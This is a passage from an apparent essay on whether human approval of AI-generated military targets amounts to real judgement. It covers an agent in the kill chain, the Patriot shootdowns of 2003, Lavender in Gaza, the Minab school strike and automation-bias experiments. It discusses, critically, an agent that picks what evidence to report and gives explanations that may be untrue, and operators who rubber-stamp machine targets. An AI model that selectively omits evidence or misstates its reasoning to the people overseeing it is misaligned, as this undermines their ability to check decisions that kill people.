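The models described so far only answered questions. An agent is a language model connected to other software so it can break a goal into steps, carry them out, check the results and try again. The philosopher Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers what happens when an army uses agents to combine data from drones, radar and intercepted messages. There is no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's command system, has such an agent at its centre. But in January 2026 the US Department of Defense announced that it would develop agents for tasks "from campaign planning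 to kill chain execution", although some developers' contracts limit such uses.

Davidovic imagines a commander who says, in ordinary language, that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks. An agent could handle the request like this:

1. It works out what would count as evidence, such as the colour of the hostage's clothes.
2. It searches the camera feeds and sends a drone to look again where the picture is poor.
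3. It finds that radar and a camera give different speeds for a truck, and treats them as two readings of the same truck.
4. It remembers that shade altered a vehicle's colour last time, and gives the colour less weight.
5. It stops when it rates the evidence as sufficient, and reports which truck probably holds the hostage, with its reasons.

If the commander then approves an attack on the other trucks, a person has made the last decision. But the software chose what to look for and when to stop, and it interpreted the sensor data. With older systems, engineers had to settle most of this in advance.

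Davidovic argues that such an approval is not enough:

1. Proposals for governing these weapons all require human judgement somewhere in the process.
2. At the very least, this means that someone's judgement must help explain why the force hit this target and not another.
3. The explanation usually lies in the data and in how someone interpreted them.
4. When an agent selects and interprets the data, a person's judgement no longer does that work.
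5. So the final sign-off does not meet even the minimum requirement.

Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was nearby and owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but she makes this mistake because of what the officer left out.

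Davidovic considers three objections. The first is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they build and test the agent. Davidovic replies that an agent that sets its own sub-goals and learns from experience can end up too far from what its developers or commander intended. The second is that people could supervise the agent as it works, but it does too much too quickly for anyone to follow without another AI system, which would do its own interpreting. The third is that a person still chooses whether to strike, which Davidovic answers with the example of the prosecutor.

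The comparison with the prosecutor is useful but proves less than Davidovic wants. Commanders have always relied on staff who leave things out, and nobody concludes that commanders therefore exercise no judgement. The difference is that a court can call the police officer, ask why the video was missing and punish a lie, whereas if an agent leaves it out, there may be nobody at that point to call. The agent can supply an explanation, but the experiments give little reason to assume it is true.

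An agent also makes nominal approval harder to recognise. The drone operator in the invented case at the start saw a score of 0.91 and a red box, and could tell that this was not much to go on. An operator who reads three paragraphs of sensible reasons may feel well informed while knowing only what the agent included.

Davidovic goes too far in calling human judgement ineffectual here "in almost any sense". A commander who sees the original footage, has an analyst review what the agent discarded, and has time to wait can still make a real decision, though the army then loses some of the speed it wanted from the agent. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and proposes better testing, safeguards that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome.

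### If the outputs always matched the best human judgement

Suppose a future model always recommended what the wisest commander would have. Functionalist philosophers of mind hold that something is a belief or a judgement because of what it does, whether in a brain or a computer. A functionalist might say that this model exercises judgement, and ask what a person could add.

Functionalism requires more than matching outputs, because the role of a judgement includes responding to evidence and fitting with other beliefs. Two systems can agree on every case so far while working very differently. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of 21 actions but did not respond at all to whether its players were pacifists. But if the model never fails, as supposed here, this objection gives an army no practical reason to distrust it.

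A model that always agreed with the wisest commanders would therefore lack very little for telling soldiers from civilians. Proportionality is different if, as Asaro argues, it has no independent right answer. In that case the model would be applying the commanders' view of what civilian lives are worth, and the commanders would still have to defend that view.

Accuracy also doesn't settle who answers for the result. Even a lawful and wise strike may kill civilians, and their relatives or a parliament can reasonably ask who accepted those deaths and why. A commander who explains the decision has to stand by that explanation under questioning, and may lose a command or go to prison if it turns out to be false. A model can write the explanation, perhaps better than the commander could, but retraining or deleting the model doesn't hold anyone accountable for the deaths.

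The accuracy of a decision does not determine whether anyone is answerable for it. A careless officer may be fully answerable for a terrible decision, while an excellent system may make good recommendations for which nobody is prepared to answer. Improving the system reduces wrongful deaths, which is a very strong reason to do it, but it does not make anyone answerable for what the system recommends.

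That person could be whoever certified the system, as Heller favours, since somebody has to decide whether its test results are convincing. But certifiers would be judging whether the software performs as expected, as Davidovic says of people who supervise agents. They would not be deciding whether to attack this truck.

A functionalist could reply that a machine might one day be answerable too. It would presumably need something to lose and commitments lasting enough for people to hold it to them. None of the war games tested for either. Asking the model would not settle whether it had them, since Gemini's account of its own character came partly from its briefing.

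## People approving a machine's targets, from Patriot missiles to Gaza and Iran

Armed forces let machines propose targets long before language models could write recommendations, and operators have killed people by accepting wrong proposals. In Iraq in 2003, in Gaza from 2023 and in Iran in 2026, a person had formal authority to decide. British and American inquiries published findings on the cases in Iraq, but most of the evidence about Gaza comes from anonymous Israeli officers, whom their own army contradicts. The Pentagon had not published its Iran investigation by late October 2026, so the public knows about it mainly through leaks.

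### Two aircraft over Iraq

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire missiles at the ones classed as threats. An operator must authorise firing in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, thinks the logic suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which works at lower altitudes, where there are far more objects a computer could misidentify. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but changed its position after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage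 every step. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble, but it had no effect.

In March 2003, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornados were flying back to their base in Kuwait at night. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, explains what happened to the second.

1. The Tornado began its descent. Patriot's computer compared its flight with the profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and found a match. The profile was very broad, because it covered missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq was known to have.
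2. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado did not answer. Its IFF equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, and its crew did not know. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.
3. A symbol appeared on the Patriot crew's screen, indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
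4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The crew obeyed their rules of engagement. They had trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", with little emphasis on spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, but the word refers to the crew working without its headquarters, not to the machine's automation.

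US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF. It concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry gives a longer and more convincing list of causes. A working IFF would have prevented the shot, but a narrower missile profile might also have prevented it, and a crew that waited probably would have too.

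On the four-part test of knowledge, evaluation, time and power to refuse, and answerability, the crew did best on power and answerability, since they could have held fire and two inquiries examined their actions. Their knowledge was poor because they had almost nothing to check the computer's classification of the object against. They had little else to evaluate, since shooting down a missile doesn't require weighing lives. A minute might have been long enough for someone with a second source of information, but this crew had only the computer's symbol and believed that waiting could kill them.

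### The order to get ready

After a Patriot missile shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April 2003 a Patriot missile nevertheless shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, and there are two accounts of how this happened.

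In Hawley's account, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that would mean.

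The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different explanation from Central Command. One battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also took the jet for a missile. Each crew's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

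If Hawley is right, a person gave the order that caused the launch, but nobody decided to fire. If Central Command is right, people did decide to fire, and they relied on agreement between batteries that was probably weaker evidence than it seemed, because batteries of the same type are liable to make the same mistakes. Hawley's version is more detailed and, unlike Central Command's summary, explains how operators could have mistaken a jet for something much faster. But the matter is not settled, because Hawley was writing fourteen years later, in what he calls a mostly personal story.

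The two accounts also differ on blame. Hawley says that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. He thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if the reprimand was never issued. White's father, a former combat pilot, said of the operators, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible".

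### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. But it also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and that air-defence systems did not share information nearly as well as people assumed. Its third complaint was that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war nine missiles came in among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

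When friendly flights far outnumber missiles, even a very accurate system is dangerous. If Patriot had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. The real proportion was lower but still high. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18%. A crew who believed that the system almost never misidentified a flight might have been right, but they would still have had good reason to doubt any particular alarm.

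Hawley writes that American air-defence systems had for about twenty years been required to have "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. Officials considered the requirement met even if there was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley regards an automated system with a badly trained crew as "de facto" fully automated. Major General Michael Vane, whose question prompted the Army's study of the crews, described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

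The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the units launched no more missiles in that war. Crews now train on incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach them to question the computer's classification. But the Army had not substantially lengthened their training by 2017, and crews were still making the same sort of mistake in tests.

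Hawley does not want an operator to approve every shot. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who check each one may let some through. The mistake in 2003 was to use a procedure meant for such an attack when almost everything in the sky was friendly.

### Lavender

For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in Gaza. They described a system called Lavender, which searched for members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 (Fortune, 2024). According to +972 Magazine, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and their homes as possible bombing targets.

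Early in the war, the officers said, the army gave general approval for using Lavender's lists without requiring anyone to check thoroughly why the machine had picked a person or to look at the raw intelligence. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said that people normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target, just to make sure it was a man. Abraham also reported that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Conversation describes another system covered by the investigation, called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted the army when a marked person came home, often to a family.

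+972 Magazine reported that officers treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision". They gave a machine's score the authority of a person's judgement, so the person who was supposed to judge had little left to do.

The Israeli military denied much of this. The IDF told the *Guardian* that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It said it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

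Part of this reply is compatible with what the officers said, because the IDF was describing what its directives require and the officers were describing what people did. The disagreement over whether Lavender is an AI system is harder to resolve, though it may be partly about terminology. A program that ranks people by how closely their data resemble those of known militants could be called a database or an AI system. Either way, the important question is whether anyone checked the people at the top of the ranking before the army bombed them.

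Other evidence supports some of the report. The IDF had earlier acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", in a statement quoted by an article in the AI Incident Database. A later NZ Herald report, based on interviews with more than a dozen people, said that Israel had greatly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, and that some of those familiar with its practices thought automation had made this possible. Renic and Schwarz, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), argue that expanding the number of targets is "the point and outcome" of such systems. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but it also warns that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. The IDF admits producing targets quickly, but the figures of 37,000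 names, 20 seconds and 10% still rest on the officers' testimony.

If the officers are right, the reviewers did not have final human authority. They knew little more than that the machine had marked a man. They did not ask whether he was a militant or whether killing him was worth the deaths of his family, and 20 seconds would have been too short to decide either question. They could presumably reject a name, but had grounds to do so only if it belonged to a woman. It is also doubtful that they were answerable for the strikes. The IDF says it investigates exceptional incidents, but a strike on a man from an approved list would probably not have looked exceptional.

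If the IDF is right, an analyst independently verified each person and a commander weighed each strike. That could pass the test even though software suggested the name. Both sides therefore seem to accept that people should have done this work.

Some soldiers preferred the machine because it was unemotional. In an interview quoted by the London Review of Books, one said that "the machine did it coldly" and expressed more trust in a "statistical mechanism". Arkin similarly argues that robots would behave better because they feel no anger. But an angry or indifferent person can still decide how high the machine's score must be, and how many members of a family may die with the target.

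### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them, or 10%, are wrong. How much reviewers reduce that share depends on how many of the 100 they catch.

| What the reviewers do | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Reject 10% of the wrong ones | 90 | 900 | 9.1% |
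| Reject 80% of the wrong ones | 20 | 900 | 2.2% |
| Reject 10% of all targets at random | 90 | 810 | 10% |

For the first three rows, in which reviewers never reject a correct target, the general formula is:

share wrong after review = e(1 − r) / (1 − er)

Here e is the share of proposals that are wrong and r is the share of the wrong ones that reviewers reject. For the second row, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.01), or about 0.091.

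The last row matters when an army cites its rejection rate as proof that people are in control. Reviewers who reject one target in ten look more careful than reviewers who approve everything, but if they reject at random, the approved list is no more accurate. To judge the review, an outsider would have to know whether the rejected targets were mistakes.

The check that +972 Magazine described would probably belong near the second row. A reviewer who checks only that the target is a man will catch the mistaken names that belong to women but miss every man the system confused with somebody else. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. If every name had been reviewed, rejecting 10% of the mistaken names would have left 3,330, and rejecting 80% would have left 740. These are not estimates of deaths, because nobody outside the army knows how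 many of the people on the list it attacked.

Careful review of a list of 37,000 names was possible, though slow. At 20 seconds per name, one person could get through the list in about 206 hours. At an hour per name, 200 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in just under three weeks. An army that thought its enemy would not wait three weeks could still have started with a shorter list.

Better software can reduce errors as much as better reviewers can. A system with an error rate of 2.2% and no review would be as accurate as the one in the third row, so these figures are relevant only to the reliability argument for human control.

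Laboratory studies of automation bias give some idea of how often people reject a machine's bad advice, but the rejection rate r also depends on what the reviewers can see. If the machine is wrong because a record is wrong, and the reviewers consult the same record, they will reject almost none of the resulting bad targets, however long they take. Something like this seems to have happened in Iran.

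### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American officers planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines images, radar data and intelligence reports and identifies possible targets. Senior officials said that Maven picked out the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary citing Reuters figures.

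Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven, and accounts of its role depend on what "target" means. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify "points of interest". If officers bombed most of these points of interest, the two descriptions differ little.

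Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes the military's statement that its AI tools "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". Newser reports that officials said humans still approved every target, though current and former defence officials drew attention to the pace and volume of the strikes.

At about 10:45 on the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, also puts the total at 157 or more. Some early reports were higher, with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) giving at least 175. President Trump initially blamed Iran, but two officials told The Intercept for *Pentagon Report* (2026) that American investigators had soon reached the preliminary conclusion that the United States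 was responsible.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall between them appeared at some time from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Air Force Times cites, and the school had its own website. News organisations have since pieced together how it ended up on a target list, mostly from unnamed officials:

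- In March, the *New York Times* reported that officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The article is reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).
- In July, CNN's three sources said that officers had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". Alerts to that effect were built into the targeting software itself, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.
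- The *Los Angeles Times*, which The Decoder summarises, reported that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and written a note. The note never reached the people choosing targets, partly because the computer systems did not communicate with each other.
- In September, Bloomberg cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and Maven included it among the places it recommended attacking on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. This account comes from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

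These reports are fairly consistent, but the headlines on two others contradict each other. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on sources who blamed people and old data. Despite its title, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists bad intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts alongside too much reliance on AI. Neither headline is a good summary. According to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school because a person had left a wrong label in a record, and people accepted the recommendation because Maven had made it. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

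In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, though this was his own assessment and not a finding of the inquiry. His statement leaves most of the four-part test unanswered. Whoever approved the strike apparently thought the building belonged to the base, and so did not know what the missiles would hit. If that person weighed the expected civilian deaths, the estimate presumably included no pupils. None of the reports suggests that the reviewers lacked the power to refuse, but Semafor points out that people who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to refuse.

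This case differs most from the Tornado's in the time available. The Patriot crew thought a missile would reach them in about a minute. The school had been there for years, and the United States helped choose the day the war began. Bloomberg reported that Maven had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Nobody has published how long a person spent on this building, but if that was too little time to look at a recent photograph, commanders had chosen that pace.

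By late October, nobody had been publicly held accountable for the strike. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school, but more than 120 days later there was no final account. Members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent said that the general reviewing the case submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command held on to it. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

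The legal position is also in dispute. The United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. Heller's soldier, who destroys an ambulance honestly believing it is a tank, commits no such crime, and an officer who saw only the old label could offer the same defence. The defence would be weaker for anyone who read the warnings and skipped the check. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the attack broke the laws of war even if nobody meant to hit a school, because the military failed to take all feasible precautions. This argument rests on the duty of the United States to the civilians in Minab, so it doesn't require proof that any one officer had a guilty mind.

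Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). But Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), which studied the American military's early use of AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the AI had reduced civilian harm. In Minab, the value of extra software would have depended largely on the data it checked. A program that compared recent satellite images with old ones might have detected the new wall and the separate entrance. If the program had instead looked up the building in the same military records, it would have confirmed that the building was a Revolutionary Guard site, and the reviewer would have seen two systems agree.

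## Experiments on whether people overrule a machine's advice to kill

Investigators can rarely tell from a real strike how well a reviewer catches a machine's mistakes, because they don't know what the reviewer would have concluded alone. In an experiment, researchers can record a person's judgement first, then deliberately give them wrong advice and see whether they change their mind.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

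Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. Each round went like this:

1. Eight greyscale images of possible targets flash past, each for about two-thirds of a second. Four carry a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies.
2. One image returns without its symbol. The participant says whether it had shown enemies or civilians, and rates their confidence from 0 to 100.
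3. A robot gives its own answer. The answer is random, and contradicts the participant half the time, whoever is right.
4. The participant answers again and gives a new confidence rating.
5. The participant fires a missile or withdraws.

Everyone played 12 rounds and never learned whether an answer was correct. They heard beforehand that mistakes could kill children, that the robot was fallible and that the final decisions were theirs.

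| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, at a university | 423, online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot contradicted it | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision to fire or withdraw when contradicted | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when contradicted | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants almost never changed their answers when the robot agreed with them. When it contradicted them, their accuracy fell from fairly good to close to chance in the first experiment and below chance in the second.

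The percentages for changed answers include both right and wrong first judgements. Because the advice was random, participants were presumably right about as often in rounds where the machine contradicted them as in other rounds. If so, the totals for the first experiment imply that they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when to keep their answers. The same calculation for the second experiment implies that they gave up 70% of their correct answers but a smaller share of their wrong ones. That difference conflicts with the paper's own statistical analysis, so the 70% is less reliable.

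Reviewers like those in the first experiment would only slightly improve the invented list of 1,000 targets, of which 100 were wrong. If they treated its advice the same way, they would reject about 34 of the wrong targets and 79 of the correct ones. Of the targets they approved, 7.4% would still be wrong, compared with 10% of the original list.

Holbrook and colleagues rightly call this overtrust, because the advice was worthless. The participants may still have reasoned sensibly, since it makes sense to change an answer if you are unsure of it and believe a second observer is competent. They had only glimpsed each image and could not look at the symbol again. In the first experiment, those who changed their answers had started with an average confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who did not.

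Holbrook and colleagues reply that participants might have noticed that the robot contradicted them half the time and concluded that it was faulty. But a person who is right 72% of the time would disagree with an adviser who is right 90% of the time in about four rounds out of 12, and few people would notice that the robot had disagreed in six rounds instead of four.

The stakes were also imaginary, since nobody was under fire or faced an inquiry afterwards. Participants were still more reluctant to change "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the game seriously. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military identification. But the participants, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, had no good way to check the machine's output.

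### Whether a human-like machine gets more trust

The second experiment compared three robots. One was an animated humanoid that talked, gestured and changed its facial expression. Another was a plain machine with a camera, which spoke the same lines. The third looked the same as the plain machine but showed its answers in a text box and did not respond to the participant's choices. People changed their identifications after 67.9% of contradictions by the humanoid, 68.9% by the plain machine that spoke and 65.1% by the one that used text. In the first experiment, whether a life-sized humanoid stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference to how often people changed their identifications.

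A conversational manner therefore added three or four percentage points, and a human-like body added nothing more. The text box was enough to change most people's answers. People who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more, but they rated it after the game, so some may have rated it highly because they had followed it. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that a human appearance would matter more in social tasks, such as judging someone's intentions.

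Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, describes a psychological theory by Nicholas Epley and colleagues that uses three factors to explain why people see minds in machines. People know far more about human beings than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to explain unfamiliar things. They do so more when they badly need to predict what something will do, and when they are lonely. There may also be an evolutionary reason. A commentary in War on the Rocks observes that a hunter who mistakes a boulder for a bear is much safer than one who makes the opposite mistake.

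Johnson expects soldiers to be especially prone to this, since they may have to rely on machines they do not understand. He suggests they could come to check a machine's work less, feel less responsible for what it does, and care more about a robot teammate than about human enemies. These are conjectures, and Johnson calls much of the discussion "conceptual and speculative" and the evidence that human-like machines cause accidents anecdotal.

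*Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams* (Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval, 2021) argues that the tendency to treat machines as if they had goals can also help. A pilot flying beside an autonomous drone has to anticipate its next move, and treating it this way may be the quickest way to do that. The paper also argues that designers could not suppress the tendency entirely and should not want to. This is plausible, because a person can say "it wants to turn left" as a shortcut without believing that the drone wants anything. But this paper, too, was written before much research on military teams existed.

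Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023) argue in *Military robots should not look like a humans* that if armies use human-shaped robots, soldiers may fire from a distance at people they mistake for robots, and someone who deliberately shot a civilian could claim to have made that mistake. Nobody has tested either prediction, and no army had human-shaped robots in the field when Mamak and Kowalczewska wrote the paper.

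Their other worry, that soldiers will put people at risk to protect a robot, has some experimental support. Mamak and Kowalczewska cite a study by Nijssen and colleagues in which some participants hesitated to sacrifice a robot to save a group of people. The University of South Australia (2019) described an experiment in which people working with a personified robot took on extra work and more personal risk to avoid endangering it. It is unknown whether soldiers in combat would do the same.

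None of these experiments varied the words used to describe a machine's output. They therefore cannot show whether an operator would defer more to a program described as "judging" a man hostile than to one described as scoring his image, or whether a name like Arkin's "guilt" misleads anyone.

### Experience with AI, and the opposite mistake

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examines whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. The study tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to tell from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they played ten timed ones, with seven or ten seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they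 then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and were allowed to change their answer. Participants were told that the advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and that this adviser had either been tested extensively or was still being tested.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This rate is much lower than in the drone game, partly because it counts rounds in which the advice agreed with them. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know.

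The pattern fits their theory, but changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since half of the advice was correct. The figure for the most knowledgeable people is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions in the AI quiz correctly.

Unlike the drone game, the study compared machine advisers with human ones. People changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, so they don't defer only to machines. But when the advisers were still being tested, people followed the AI more than the human.

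Civilians in an online survey may behave differently from soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains officers. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), they compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because the AI advice was correct in many of the trials. When it was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and civilians in 18.2%.

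Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI probably explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of practice answers correct, while the civilians got 52%, about what they would have got by guessing. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this and for background in AI. But the civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries. The cadets were also students, with no more experience of real targeting decisions than most of the civilians.

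Both groups seemed to make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, far more often. By the researchers' count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which correct advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the algorithm confirmed it would then count as having rejected good advice. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number that all the easier rounds with AI advice should have produced (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524).

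People do sometimes reject a machine's advice when it is correct. In Holbrook's first experiment, participants apparently kept about 28% of their wrong answers when the robot happened to be right. Kahn and colleagues say the USS Vincennes's combat system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and shot it down. Teaching operators to distrust machines in general could therefore also kill people.

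People may be more sceptical of a machine when its advice is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military dilemmas, participants received advice from a robot or a human. Many questioned whether a robot could understand morality, and one wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". None mentioned following the advice blindly. Participants' stated reasons are weak evidence of what influenced them, but the contrast with the drone game is plausible. An operator may reject a machine's advice on whether killing is justified and still accept its identification of the people in the picture as enemies. In the drone game, accepting that identification usually settled whether to fire.

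### Which remedies researchers have tested

One common proposal is to make operators commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in the drone game did this and still changed most of the answers that the robot contradicted. The aircraft studies used the same order. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so judging first may still reduce deference somewhat, but it does not prevent deference when people are unsure of what they saw.

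Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further by requiring a period of deliberation or showing the machine's advice only if the operator asks for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures intended to make people think analytically reduced overreliance on AI. The task was planning healthy meals, so the result may not apply to an operator with ten seconds and dozens of targets. An operator under that pressure might ask for the advice every time.

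A simpler measure is to tell people how well a system has been tested, and the aircraft studies did test how this affects behaviour. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the matched civilians made almost no distinction. This is encouraging, since an officer ought to care whether a system has passed its tests. But the label was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice in the experiment, so although cadets used the information, the result doesn't show that it made them more accurate.

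The evidence for training is suggestive at best, because people were not randomly assigned to become cadets. Making the machine more reliable does not solve the problem of deference either. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A consistently accurate system could still cause fewer deaths overall, but its operators would be poor at catching the mistakes that remained.

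Some failures come from an army's procedures or its commanders' choices rather than the operator's psychology. If procedures tell operators to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, an operator who obeys is not showing bias, as Kahn and colleagues point out. In the case of Israel's use of Lavender, they think early reports that reviewers had only seconds per target were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Better-trained reviewers would not have changed that level.

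### What the public accepts

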